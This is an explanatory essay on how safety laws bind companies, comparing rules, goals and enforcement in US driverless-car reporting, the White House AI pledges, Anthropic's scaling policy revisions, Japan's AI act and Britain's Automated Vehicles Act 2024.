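# Safety goals and enforceable thresholds in vehicle, drug and AI law

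## What a safety law can ask of a company

A safety law is a statute, or a regulation made under one, that aims to keep a product or an activity from injuring people. Governments have long had such laws for cars, medicines, food and factories, and in the last few years have begun writing them for the companies that build the most capable AI systems. These laws differ greatly in what they require. Some state a result that legislators hope for but attach no duty to it. Others set a test, and a company whose product fails cannot sell it or has to pay. People disagree about which kinds of law change what companies do, and about whether the strict ones drive companies elsewhere.

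### From statute to sanction

Suppose a legislature passes a statute whose only requirement for lorry brakes is that they be adequate. Legislators rarely know what distance a loaded lorry needs to stop, so the statute also gives a regulator, a government agency with specialist staff, the power to define "adequate". The regulator then writes a rule that a fully loaded lorry travelling at 50 miles an hour must stop within 60 metres. People could still disagree about whether a lorry meets the rule, because it stops sooner on dry tarmac with new tyres than on a wet road with worn ones. The regulator therefore also sets a test procedure that specifies the road surface, the load, the state of the tyres and the number of attempts. Two engineers on opposite sides of a dispute would then measure whether brakes are adequate in the same way.

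Laws differ over who must produce evidence that the lorry passes, and when. Under premarket approval, a regulator must agree, based on evidence, before the maker may sell the product. Under self-certification, the maker declares that its product meets the rules and starts selling, and the regulator checks afterwards, perhaps by buying a lorry from a dealer and testing it on a track. The difference matters most when evidence is missing. Premarket approval then blocks sales, so the company loses revenue during any delay, whereas self-certification lets sales continue until the regulator finds a fault, so the regulator has to look for one.

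The last part of a safety law is the sanction. A civil penalty is money a company pays the government for breaking a rule, without a criminal conviction. A recall legally requires the maker to notify owners of a defect and remedy it for free. For a maker with 40,000 faulty lorries on the road, the repairs may cost far more than the penalty.

A legislature can also choose when to impose a penalty. In *law, public enforcement of*, an encyclopedia entry on the economics of enforcement, Polinsky and Shavell (2008) compare punishing a risky act, such as storing chemicals in a substandard tank, with punishing the harm if the tank ruptures. Because most substandard tanks never rupture, a fine for using one can be smaller than a fine for a rupture and deter just as well, which helps when the company could never pay for a spill. However, harm is often easier to observe and to value in money than risk.

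### Five forms of demand

Many laws include only part of that chain. A government worried about how fast lorries drive through towns could write any of the following.

| Form of demand | Road-speed version | What a haulage company could pay a penalty for |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Safety goal | No road deaths by 2040 | Nothing |
| Open standard | Drive safely | Driving that a court later finds unsafe |
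| Safety threshold | No faster than 30 miles an hour in town | Driving at 31 |
| Coverage threshold | The speed rules apply only to lorries above 7.5 tonnes | Nothing by itself: the number decides whose lorries the other rules reach |
| Company-written rule | Write a speed plan, publish it and keep to it | Having no plan, or breaking its own |

A safety goal has no test that a company can pass or fail. If a country misses its goal of ending road deaths by 2040, no haulier has broken the law as a result, though a minister may have to explain the failure. An open standard does bind the haulier, but regulators and courts decide case by case what it requires.

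A safety threshold has a clear pass mark and a sanction for missing it, but it can misjudge individual cases. *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, an article on how legal rules miss their purpose, uses an example from the legal philosopher Frederick Schauer. Drivers can follow "Speed Limit 55", and police can enforce it, far more consistently than "drive safely". Yet some driving above 55 is safe and some below it is dangerous. Schauer calls a rule overinclusive when it catches harmless conduct and underinclusive when it lets harmful conduct through. Most countries have speed limits even though they err in both ways.

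Readers of a statute easily mistake a coverage threshold for a safety requirement because it is also a number. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which California's governor requested, defines this kind of threshold as a simple decision rule that compares some quantity with a fixed value and gives more scrutiny to whoever exceeds it. One of its examples is the US Fair Labor Standards Act, which exempts businesses with under $500,000 in annual revenue from certain record-keeping duties. That figure doesn't specify how employers must treat staff, just as a 7.5-tonne threshold doesn't set a lorry's speed limit. Risk also rises smoothly while the threshold is sharp, so a 7.4-tonne lorry escapes rules that apply to one barely heavier. Someone also has to check who exceeds the threshold. Citing an earlier New York policy on AI, the report warns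 that a law may have little effect where companies alone decide whether it covers them, because so few comply.

The company-written rule applies at a different stage of a firm's activity. Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, distinguish between regulating a firm's planning, its actions and its results. The 30 limit governs driving itself, a cap on the number of people a haulier's lorries injure would govern results, and a compulsory speed plan would govern planning. In one of the paper's cases, the US Department of Agriculture issued rules in 1996 that required meat and poultry plants to identify their own hazards, choose the points in production at which to control them, set a limit for each point and keep records. Plants did not need advance approval for these plans, but the department could later find a plan inadequate.

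Coglianese and Lazer conclude that this approach can work well where firms differ a lot from one another and regulators would struggle to measure the results directly. Each firm knows its own machinery best, but it also sets its own limits, so a haulier whose plan allows 45 miles an hour past a school can follow the plan perfectly and still drive too fast. Much therefore depends on whether the regulator may reject a bad plan. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) adds that a company that monitors itself closely produces evidence that a regulator can later use against it, so it may prefer to monitor itself less closely.

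Statutes mix these forms. A single act can open with a goal, apply only above a certain size, and require a written plan from everyone it covers.

### Rules and standards

Legal theorists have long argued over whether a law should say "30 miles an hour", which they call a rule, or "drive safely", which they call a standard. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) analyzes this choice in terms of cost and timing. With a rule, the regulator works out what the law requires before anyone acts, for example by studying injuries and hearing objections from hauliers before settling on 30. With a standard, much of that work waits until a driver has acted and a court must decide whether the driving was safe. Rules therefore tend to cost more to write. Standards tend to cost more to use, because each driver has to guess what a court would think, perhaps with a lawyer's help, and each court has to repeat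 the inquiry.

The regulator pays the cost of writing once, while the cost of use comes back every time. So it matters how often the same conduct recurs. Say the rule costs $2 million more to write than the standard and saves $500 on each occasion when somebody has to apply it. The rule then pays for itself after 4,000 occasions. Driving through towns gets there almost at once. A strange kind of accident that happens every ten years never will, and a regulator who wrote a detailed rule for each one would waste most of the effort. (Courts narrow the gap a little, since an early judgment can guide later drivers.)

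Kaplow also argued that when people can easily find out what a rule requires, they are more likely to comply with it than with a standard whose content is settled only after they act. A company unsure of what a standard requires may gamble on a lenient court or, as Polinsky and Shavell note of fault-based liability, take excessive precautions to avoid being wrongly found careless.

Kaplow (2012), in *General Characteristics of Rules*, distinguishes how detailed a law is from when that detail is decided. For example, a regulator could publish a very detailed rule that sets speed limits by weight, weather and time of day. A court could also apply the standard "drive safely" very simply, by asking in every case only whether the driver went over 30.

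The cost argument assumes that whoever writes the rule can find the right answer in advance, and that it will stay right for long enough to justify the effort. That assumption is less safe for new technology. In 1992 the US Congress passed a law on home copying of music, expecting digital tape recorders to become common in homes. Its detailed definitions left out recordings stored on computer hard drives. *The Governance Misspecification Problem* recounts that when the record industry sued the maker of an early MP3 player, an appeals court held that the device fell outside the act. Congress had done all the work of writing a detailed rule that got very little use.

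### Precise is one thing, enforced is another

Setting a numerical speed limit does not ensure that anyone enforces it. Suppose one town has a limit of 30 but no patrols or cameras, while in another the law requires only safe driving but officers stand at the main junctions and take somebody to court every week. Lorries probably go slower in the second town.

Regulators sometimes enforce broad duties strictly. European data-protection law requires companies to handle personal data fairly and for a legitimate purpose, but sets no measurable threshold for either. Regulators in France, Britain, Italy and Greece acted against Clearview AI, whose software had collected more than three billion images of faces, and held the company responsible for what its software did. Conversely, Reed and colleagues describe a common pattern in which duties that look absolute on paper soften once a regulator publishes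 guidance, because enforcement policies are often lenient toward companies that followed it. They place the resulting duty above reasonable care but well short of absolute.

Precise rules still help an enforcer. A speed reading costs less to prove in court than a lack of care, so a fixed budget covers more cases, though the agency must be given that budget in the first place. The economist George Stigler bases his theory in *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws* (1974) on the observation that a state with enough policemen could identify almost every speeding car, but no society pays for that many. He adds that an agency needs incentives, as well as instructions, to enforce a law efficiently.

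### When breaking the rule pays

How much enforcement is enough to change a company's mind? The usual answer goes back to Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay first published in 1968, which treats an offender as someone who compares the expected gain from an offence with the gain from doing something else. For a company facing a fine, the condition for deterrence is

chance of being caught × penalty > gain from breaking the rule.

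Stigler multiplies a one-in-ten chance by a $1,000 fine and gets an expected punishment of $100. A haulier who earns an extra $150 per trip by speeding would still profit. In this calculation, doubling either the fine or the number of checks raises the expected punishment to $200, which makes speeding unprofitable. In practice, the two changes may have different effects. Becker reports a common view among people with judicial experience that the likelihood of conviction affects offending more than the size of the punishment, though he found no prominent theory that explained it.

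Inspectors' mistakes weaken the deterrent. With the same $2,000 fine, inspectors might wrongly clear one in five of the speeding drivers they check and wrongly fine one in ten of the drivers who kept to the limit. A haulier who speeds would then expect to pay $160 a trip, and one who obeys would expect to pay $20. Speeding would add only $140 in expected fines, less than the $150 it earns, so it would be profitable again. Polinsky and Shavell show that, in general, both kinds of error shrink the difference in expected fines between obeying and disobeying. Open standards are more prone to this problem than speed limits, because there is more to get wrong.

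A company that breaks a safety law risks a recall, a lost licence, a lawsuit from an injured pedestrian and bad publicity as well as a fine, though it may go bankrupt before it pays. The gain from breaking the law grows with the size of the business, so a penalty capped at a fixed sum may deter a firm with three lorries but be a minor expense for one with three thousand.

Even when a threshold is well enforced, a company that meets the required standard of care often owes nothing for the harm that remains. As Polinsky and Shavell observe, it therefore has no reason to count that harm when it decides how much of the activity to undertake. For example, a haulage company could double its number of lorries while keeping every one of them within a 30 limit.

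### Evidence that a law changed conduct

The deterrence condition predicts how a calculating company would respond to a law. Measurements from before and after the law can show what companies did, but they can mislead on their own. Suppose the average speed of lorries above 7.5 tonnes falls from 36 to 31 miles an hour in the year after the limit begins. Over the same period, the average speed of vans, which the law does not cover, falls from 36 to 34, perhaps because fuel became more expensive. The law's effect then looks closer to three miles an hour than five.

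This sort of comparison can mislead. Vans stuck behind slower lorries slow down too, which hides part of the effect. Hauliers may have fitted speed limiters before the bill passed, so the "before" figure already includes some of the law's effect. Some may have replaced their 8-tonne lorries with 7-tonne ones, a change in behaviour that did not make pedestrians safer. Comparing the same companies across two countries, only one of which has the law, avoids some of these problems but adds others. For example, a company that redesigns its lorries for one market may sell the new design in both.

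The hardest part is working out what firms would have done anyway. If most hauliers already had speed plans, a law requiring such plans will show near-perfect compliance on its first day, which is weak evidence that the law changed anything. Better evidence would be documents showing that a company tightened a plan, held back a product or began to run a test because of the law. A duty that merely repeats current practice may still stop companies from dropping the practice later, when a competitor does without it, but nobody can observe that effect until the competitive pressure arrives.

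Regulators' enforcement records, which cover inspections, orders, penalties and lawsuits, are relatively easy to find, and people rely on them too much. Stigler quoted the US Federal Trade Commission's figures for its work on truthful labelling of furs and textiles in fiscal 1966, when its staff inspected 12,625 plants and settled 213 cases. He complained that the agency had no criterion for judging from such totals how much enforcement was right. Penalties are just as hard to interpret. If a regulator fines nobody for ten years, the industry may be complying or the regulator may not have checked. Finding out requires measuring the products themselves, such as lorries.

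## Goals without duties: voluntary guidance, company pledges and promotion laws

Companies can't violate a safety goal, so there is no enforcement record to examine, but a goal could still change what they do. Driverless cars in the US are a good test case because the same regulator first asked companies to explain their safety work and a few years later ordered them to report their crashes.

### Asking driverless-car companies to explain themselves

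The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) writes US vehicle safety standards. In 2016 it had no standard for automated driving systems, which do all the driving within set limits such as a mapped area, and no agreed way to test them. That September it issued guidance instead, with a plan for developers to send it safety self-assessments, in which a company describes how it keeps its system safe. A second version a year later listed 12 areas for a report to cover, including cybersecurity, how the car detects objects and what it does after a crash. NHTSA did not require anyone to follow the guidance or file a report, and did not offer to approve the reports it received. It wanted the reports to show the public that companies were thinking about safety, and to help the industry settle on its own norms.

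Companies were slow to respond. Leon (2018), in *Few Automakers Reported On Self-Driving Car Safety To White House*, found that only General Motors, Ford and Waymo had filed after a year. Consumer Watchdog, a campaign group, republished statements from three carmakers that had not filed. Honda said it had no plan to file soon, Hyundai said it would release nothing yet, and Toyota said it would "continue to explore" the idea. In February 2019, NHTSA publicly thanked the 12 companies that had taken part by then.

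The number of voluntary safety reports had reached 16 by November 2019, according to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a separate federal body that investigates accidents and can recommend changes but cannot order them. At that point 62 developers held permits to test automated cars in California. To test on public roads there, each had to get a permit and accept its conditions on operator training and crash reporting. FreightWaves' *Uber AV crash spotlights federal inaction on safety* reported that a year later there were 23 reports from 66 permit holders.

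NHTSA's *Voluntary Safety Self-Assessment* index now lists 26 companies, plus nine whose dead links the agency has removed. Neither Honda nor Toyota is listed under its own name. In a notice about the paperwork for these assessments, NHTSA (2021) cut its estimate of the time the industry would spend each year from 86,100 hours to 12,000, partly because it expected companies to respond less often.

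NTSB investigators found that the reports differed considerably in detail and in the topics they discussed. They blamed the cursory guidance, the lack of any assessment by NHTSA and the fact that filing was optional. NHTSA had, for example, only "encouraged" companies "to consider whether it is reasonable and appropriate" for a test car to monitor its human operator's attention. Becic, an NTSB investigator, told an audience in 2020 that some reports were quite technical and others were "marketing brochures".

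Uber filed its first self-driving safety report in November 2018, more than seven months after one of its test cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona. *Uber Expands Self-Driving Safety Report After NTSB Slams Culture* (Laing, 2020) reports that, after the NTSB criticised its safety culture, Uber promised to publish more. Uber is only one company, but the death and the public criticism seem to have influenced it more than the invitation to report voluntarily did.

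In 2019 the NTSB concluded that compulsory self-assessment reports, evaluated by NHTSA, would provide a uniform minimum check and help states write their own rules. It recommended that NHTSA require a report from anyone testing automated vehicles on public roads and judge whether each plan had adequate safeguards. At the NTSB's meeting, board member Jennifer Homendy accused NHTSA of putting technology ahead of saving lives, according to the Northwest Arkansas Democrat-Gazette (2019). The self-assessments are still voluntary.

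### What changed when reporting became compulsory

In June 2021 NHTSA ordered named manufacturers and operators to report certain crashes, with a civil penalty that could accrue for each day of a violation. The *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* covers automated driving systems and the driver-assistance systems, common in ordinary cars, that steer and control speed while a human watches the road. A company must report if either kind of system was in use within 30 seconds of a crash that met the order's criteria for injury or damage. Before the order, the crash notifications NHTSA received were limited and varied by manufacturer.

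The agency has since loosened the duty but kept it. The second amendment, effective in May 2023, included changes that the industry had originally sought, according to the law firm Ballard Spahr (2023). The third, from June 2025, gives companies five days to report the worst crashes and lets them report lesser ones monthly. It also exempts minor crashes of automated vehicles below a property-damage threshold. An earlier version was due to expire in April 2026, and according to Mondaq, NHTSA planned to write the order into permanent rules. NHTSA's published report files run to 15 May 2026.

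Those files contain far more about what happened on the road than the self-assessments did, but they are hard to use to compare companies. Companies do not have to report how many vehicles they run or how far those vehicles travel, so a high crash count may only mean a large fleet. A carmaker whose vehicles transmit crash data automatically will also learn of, and report, more crashes than one that waits for customers to complain.

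Cruise, a driverless-taxi company owned by General Motors, received the best-known penalty under the order. On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a hit-and-run driver knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise car. The car hit her, stopped, then moved off again and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise gave NHTSA the video the next day, before filing its written report. But it left the dragging out of both that report and the follow-up eight days later, and first included it in an update on 3 November. Under NHTSA's *Consent Order*, signed in September 2024, Cruise agreed to pay $1.5 million. It had also reviewed its earlier reports and added missing details to four of them.

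For a subsidiary of General Motors, $1.5 million is a small sum. Cruise probably lost more when California revoked its licence, which Fortune (2024) reported along with a nationwide halt to driverless operations and a recall of all 950 cars. The consent order's reporting requirements are more interesting than the penalty. For two years, Cruise had to report every 90 days on its mileage by postcode, its software changes, its traffic violations and the benchmarks it used to decide whether to expand. NHTSA's voluntary guidance had never required any company to disclose as much.

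The two schemes are hard to compare directly because a crash report records one event, whereas a self-assessment covers a company's whole approach to safety and is harder to write frankly. Neither scheme required a car to drive well. But companies faced no penalty for leaving an embarrassing fact out of a self-assessment, while Cruise paid a penalty and was placed under two years of supervision for leaving one out of a crash report.

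### Scoring the White House pledges

In July 2023, seven AI companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, made eight commitments to the White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. They promised, among other things, to have testers attack their models in search of dangerous behaviour, to reward outsiders who report flaws, and to publish what their models can and cannot do. They also promised to protect their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone who steals them can run the model. The companies said they intended to keep these commitments until regulations on the same issues came into force, but the White House set up no mechanism to check whether they did.

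Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, checked the companies' compliance from outside. They broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no items, using the pledges' own wording, and searched for documents that each of the 16 companies had published up to the end of 2024. A company got a point only if its published documents showed that it had done what the item described. Two researchers separately scored all 480 company-item pairs and agreed on 363, and the whole team settled the rest. Most of the disagreement came from vague wording in the pledges and differences in how much companies published.

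The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, with 25 items out of 30 (83%), and Apple scored lowest, with 13%. Companies did worst on the commitment to protect model weights, where 11 scored zero and none got full marks. Wang and colleagues give the average for that commitment as 17% in their summary and 22.9% in their results. The lower figure fits the company scores they describe. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government, through agreements that let the US AI Safety Institute test their models. No company got the point for helping citizens understand what AI can do.

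Some of the high scores mean little. All 16 companies published their models' capabilities, which they had a commercial reason to do anyway. The commitment on labelling AI-made images and sound had the highest average, 92%, but half of the companies had no models that make images or sound, so they met most of its items automatically. The other eight still averaged 84%. The scorers were also lenient where the text was vague. Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with a child-safety charity, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

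A low score doesn't prove that a company broke its pledge, because the study measured only what companies published. A company that scored zero on model-weight security may have poor security, or good security that it keeps private to avoid helping thieves. Wang and colleagues accept this, but point out that every security item was met publicly by at least one company, so the others could probably disclose more.

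It is also unclear whether the pledges caused any of the good behaviour, because there are no scores from before July 2023 to compare with. The companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69% and those that signed in September averaged 45%. Both groups had more than 15 months to act before the scoring, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the pledges already fitted the first group's business better. The study shows at most that signing did not produce uniform behaviour, and that companies did least on items such as weight security, where the work is expensive and customers cannot see it.

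### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic made a much more specific promise on its own in its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023. If a model crossed a stated level of capability, such as being able to help someone make a biological weapon, the company would need stricter safeguards against misuse and theft. Anthropic called this a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. Williams and Freund write in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that this implied the company would pause if it could not put those measures in place.

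The third version, effective 24 February 2026, removed that language. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and states that the company "cannot commit" to following the industry-wide recommendations on its own. The policy also adds a published roadmap of safety goals, which are "not hard commitments", and a report every three to six months on the risks of Anthropic's models.

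In the new policy, Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others continued, the least careful companies would set the pace. In a post accompanying the change, Anthropic (2026) added that the capability levels had proved hard to apply. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing did not show that the risk was high. It also said that governments had moved slowly, and that one company might be unable to provide some of the safeguards it had planned for stronger models, including protection against the most capable state hackers.

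Even an early version of Anthropic's pledge let the company loosen its rules in an "extreme emergency", and a later one let it do so if a competitor was about to reach the same capability without equivalent safeguards. Williams and Freund, who had already thought a pause unlikely, point out that many people nevertheless read the pledge as binding and that Anthropic did not correct them. They still support the change because they think admitting a constraint is better than keeping a commitment the company would not honour. They also note that the change did not weaken any existing protection.

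The policy changed Anthropic's conduct while compliance was affordable. The company credits the policy with prompting it to develop filters that block requests for help with chemical and biological weapons, which went into use in May 2025 at what the company calls reasonable cost. Keeping the promise to pause would have been far more expensive, and Anthropic withdrew the promise before it had to pause. No regulator or court had any say in the withdrawal. By the end of May 2026 Anthropic had revised the policy three more times.

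### Japan's law without penalties

A statute can also set goals. Japan's parliament passed its first law specifically about AI on 28 May 2025, and all of it was in force by 1 September. Japanese Law Translation's *Act on Promotion of Research and Development, and Utilization of Artificial Intelligence-related* (2025) shows that the law promotes AI, as its title suggests. Under Article 7, businesses that develop or use AI are to "endeavor" to become more efficient and create new industries by using it actively, and they "must cooperate" with government measures.

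The act has no penalty for a company that refuses, although the second phrase sounds like a duty. It gives most of the work to the government. Under Article 13, the government must write guidelines in line with international norms, and under Article 16 it must study cases in which AI has harmed people's rights and give companies guidance and advice. The closest the act comes to a threat is a final clause requiring the government to review how the act is working and take any measures it finds necessary. Japan could have gone further, since the Montreal AI Ethics Institute reports that the government had signalled a preference for strong regulation in early 2024.

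So far the act's results have been within government. It created a headquarters for AI strategy, chaired by the prime minister and including every cabinet minister, and the government has adopted the national plan that the act required. According to the OECD's summary, one of the plan's principles is to promote innovation while mitigating risks. Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding Japan's AI Promotion Act* describes the law as a significant move away from relying on guidance alone. The change is small for companies, because they can still ignore the advice without breaking any rule that carries a penalty. There is no evidence yet that any company has altered a product because of the act, but it is early to expect much after little more than a year.

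### A request with export controls behind it

The United States took almost the opposite approach in June 2026. An executive order called for a "voluntary framework" under which developers would give the government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before release, and it disclaimed any licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used its power over exports to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which did not return until 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. An analysis published by *Lawfare* in October 2026, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, calls the outcome a licensing system in practice.

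The request is voluntary on paper, because a company that declines to share a model has not broken the executive order. But a company deciding whether to decline will weigh the possible consequences, as it would weigh a fine. Suppose a developer earns $10 million a day from a new model and believes that refusing early access adds a one-in-ten chance of losing that income for 19 days, the length of Anthropic's withdrawal. Refusing then has an expected cost of $19 million. The Commerce Department may have had reasons unrelated to early access for acting against Anthropic, but that wouldn't matter much to the calculation, because other developers had seen that the government could take a product off the market and was willing to.

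Britain has no such power. The UK AI Security Institute also tests models by agreement, but companies can decline or reject its findings, as *Simple summary of AI Safety laws* (Miller, Matilda and PauseAI UK, 2026) points out. The briefing, from a campaign group that wants stricter law, cites a *TIME* report that Google DeepMind did not give the institute access to Gemini 2.5 Pro before release.

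The American framework is therefore closer to premarket approval than to a safety goal, but it is less predictable. A drug company knows roughly what evidence it must submit, whereas an AI developer in the summer of 2026 had no published test to pass. In early November, *The Information* reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework. A company in that position has good reason to agree to whatever officials ask. This may produce more cooperation than any of the pledges above, but outsiders cannot tell whether that cooperation makes anyone safer.

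### The case for setting goals anyway

People who defend goals mostly see them as a step towards something firmer. Their argument can be set out like this:

1. A published goal signals what a company considers dangerous, and falling short of it is embarrassing.
2. Shared goals help competitors coordinate on a precaution that none of them wants to pay for alone.
3. Goals prepare later law, because legislators can copy practices that companies have already tried.
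4. So when a technology is too new for anyone to write a good test, a government should set goals rather than wait.

The signal is easy to send. A company with poor safety practices can publish a brochure, or publish nothing, and Wang and colleagues warn that a public commitment can create an illusion of action. One counterargument is that precise goals are harder to fake. Anthropic's conditions were specific enough that its staff had to build something to meet them, and outsiders can score a company against written goals, as happened with the White House pledges. This argument is stronger for detailed policies than for promises such as "advancing privacy", which almost any company could claim to be keeping.

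Coordination has worked better than one might expect. Williams and Freund count 11 other companies that adopted frameworks similar to Anthropic's. But any company can leave, and the incentive to do so is greatest when the precautions are most burdensome. Anthropic gave almost exactly this reason for changing its own policy in 2026, and Semafor quotes an executive on the futility of unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". One possible answer is to make promises conditional. Anthropic's new policy includes commitments to follow its stricter recommendations where it is confident that other relevant developers are doing so. For this to work, someone has to verify what the other developers do, and at present they mostly report on themselves. Williams and Freund reasonably conclude that a company that sees this as a collective action problem should lobby harder for regulation.

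The claim that goals lead to later law is the hardest to judge, since goals can also delay law by making it look unnecessary. In 2016 NHTSA said that it might eventually make the self-assessments compulsory. By the NTSB's 2019 report, NHTSA had published two more versions of the guidance, and the NTSB saw no sign that it intended to write safety standards for automated driving. But there might have been no standards without the guidance either, and AI law has developed differently. In September 2025, two years after Anthropic published the first safety framework, California enacted a law requiring large developers to publish and follow such frameworks. New York followed that December.

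## Goals that bind the regulator: Britain's law on self-driving vehicles

Britain has written its safety goals for driverless cars into a statute, the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, whereas NHTSA never had a statute for its self-assessments. Most of the goals bind the government and affect a company only when it asks for permission to put a car on the road. The Act became law on 20 May 2024, but Part 1, which creates the permission scheme, had not come into force by June 2026.

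### The self-driving test and the two aims

Under section 1, a vehicle passes the "self-driving test" if its maker designed or adapted it to drive itself and it can do so "safely and legally". Driving itself means that equipment controls the vehicle and nobody is watching the road, ready to step in. A vehicle travels safely if it meets "an acceptably safe standard", and legally if it has "an acceptably low risk" of breaking traffic law, but the act gives no number for either. The result also depends on where and in what conditions the vehicle is meant to drive, so the same car could pass for motorways and fail for town centres.

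The transport secretary, a government minister, decides whether a vehicle passes and must have "particular regard" to a statement of safety principles when deciding. This means giving the principles real weight, but not necessarily treating them as a checklist. Section 2 requires the minister to write that statement, "framed with a view to securing" two aims: authorised vehicles should be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and British roads should be safer with the vehicles than without them.

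The aims have less force at each step between them and the car. They shape the principles, which then inform the transport secretary's own judgment. A car that drives slightly worse than a careful human does not break section 2, because that section sets no rules for cars. Nor would any company commit an offence just because the roads became no safer. At most, someone could ask a court to review whether the transport secretary had written or used the principles properly.

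Section 2 does have one binding effect, which is that the transport secretary cannot authorise any vehicle until both Houses of Parliament have approved the statement. American developers could ignore NHTSA's guidance and keep testing, whereas in Britain an unfinished set of goals delays every authorisation.

Section 38 requires the transport secretary to monitor how authorised vehicles perform, assess how far that performance fits the principles, and publish a report every year. The section does not require any action if the report finds that performance falls short of the principles. Section 39 adds a duty to make arrangements for investigating incidents and deciding whether to use the enforcement powers.

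### What a company can lose

The clauses that can hurt a company are elsewhere in Part 1.

| Section | Whom it binds | What a company risks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 and 3: self-driving test and power to authorise | The company, with the transport secretary as judge | Refusal of authorisation |
| 2: the two aims | The transport secretary | Nothing directly, but no authorisations until Parliament approves the principles |
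| 8: suspension and withdrawal | The company | Losing authorisation after a broken requirement, a traffic infraction or a failure to keep passing the test |
| 24 and 25: safety information | The company, and managers responsible for the information | Fines, and prison for individuals |
| 34 to 36: civil sanctions | The company | Orders to change its conduct, compensation and monetary penalties |
| 38: yearly monitoring | The transport secretary | Nothing directly |

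The traffic infraction is the closest thing in the table to a pass mark. A self-driving car commits one if it does anything that would be an offence, or would incur a penalty charge, had a person been in control. A car doing 31 mph in a 30 mph zone therefore gives the transport secretary grounds to fine the company or suspend its authorisation. The transport secretary can also suspend on suspicion, while investigating. The act takes its numerical limits from ordinary traffic law and sets none for safety in general.

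This definition also applies the "careful and competent" standard to companies. Careless driving, an offence in Britain, means driving below the standard expected of a competent and careful driver. A self-driving car that drives carelessly would commit an infraction, whatever the company's overall crash record. Courts have applied this open standard to human drivers for decades.

The harshest penalties apply when a company gives the government false or misleading safety information, or fails to provide safety information that the scheme requires. Either is an offence, though the company has a defence if it took all reasonable precautions. The manager it names as responsible for the information can also be prosecuted, as can senior managers who consented to the offence. Individuals can face up to five years in prison, or up to 14 if the missing information would have revealed a heightened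 risk and somebody then died or was seriously injured in that kind of incident. In Britain, an omission like the one that cost Cruise $1.5 million could lead to a criminal trial.

The government must set a maximum monetary penalty in later regulations and may tie it to a company's turnover, which would avoid the weakness of a fixed cap. None of this has been put into practice yet, so there is no enforcement record to examine.

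### How safe is careful and competent?

The choice of comparator goes back to a four-year review by the Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission, independent bodies that recommend changes to the law. They consulted on three candidate standards. A self-driving car could have to be:

- as safe as a competent and careful human driver,
- as safe as a human driver who does not cause a fault accident, or
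- safer overall than the average human driver.

These standards would require quite different evidence. The average includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones, so a fairly mediocre machine could beat it just because it is never drunk or tired. Statisticians can at least measure an average. An examiner in the passenger seat can judge whether someone drives competently and carefully, but crash statistics don't count such drivers separately. The fault-accident standard is the strictest, since plenty of careful drivers eventually cause a crash.

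Everyone who responded to the commissions agreed that the cars should be safer than human drivers in general, but they disagreed about how much safer. The commissions concluded that the choice was essentially political and recommended that ministers make it.

Ministers chose the first option and consulted on it in 2022. The Department for Transport's *Self-driving vehicles* (2024) reports that, of only 66 responses, 56% were in favour, 39% against and 5% neutral, or roughly 37 in favour and 26 against. None of the opponents thought the standard too strict. Among organisations, 73% were in favour, which implies that only about a third of individuals were. Such a small, self-selected group is weak evidence of public opinion, but the respondents most likely to meet these cars as pedestrians or passengers seem to have been the least satisfied.

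In June 2026 the government published a draft of the principles for comment. The Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026) sets the standard as "equivalent to" careful and competent drivers, although the act would allow a higher one. Self-driving vehicles should:

1. obey traffic law and the Highway Code, Britain's official guide to road rules
2. keep control at all times
3. predict, detect and respond to hazards
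4. adapt to the road and the weather
5. behave predictably
6. improve road safety in Great Britain for all
7. interact safely with all road users, particularly those most at risk
8. interact safely with emergency services
9. drive themselves only within the limits they were designed for
10. take account of the territory where they will operate.

An examiner could check most of these by watching the car. The sixth is harder to check, because tests of a single vehicle before it goes on sale cannot show that it will improve road safety across a country. The tenth is more demanding than it looks. Under the draft, a developer that compares its cars with human drivers should use comparable places and a sufficiently representative sample of British drivers who are sober, attentive and law-abiding, so a good result against the average American driver would not be enough.

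The principles may also affect companies after authorisation. Lightwood (2026) told Parliament in the written statement that launched the draft, *New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles*, that the transport secretary may consider the principles when deciding whether to investigate an incident or impose a sanction.

### The argument over a higher standard

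The government said it had not set a standard above "careful and competent" because it wanted to match international rules and feared that extra requirements would delay cars that might save lives. It also cited industry respondents, who had told it that nobody had defined a higher standard or could measure one.

That last objection applies almost as well to the standard the government chose. In *Automated vehicles* (2026), the Department for Transport summarised 80 responses to a 2025 call for evidence. Some respondents argued that "careful and competent" is not an objective measure and that case law provides no absolute standard for it. The department accepted that no clear definition had emerged. One alternative that respondents proposed was to require the cars to be ten times safer than human drivers, which would be hard to prove but is easier to define than carefulness.

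Those who wanted a higher standard also argued that a machine which never tires should have to do better than a good human driver, and that the public expects more of machines than of people. The second point has some support in research the department cites by DG Cities, an urban innovation company, which found that raising the standard above "careful and competent" could significantly increase public support. In the department's own workshops, people accepted "careful and competent" more readily once they understood that it was better than average, though they often found the phrase ambiguous.

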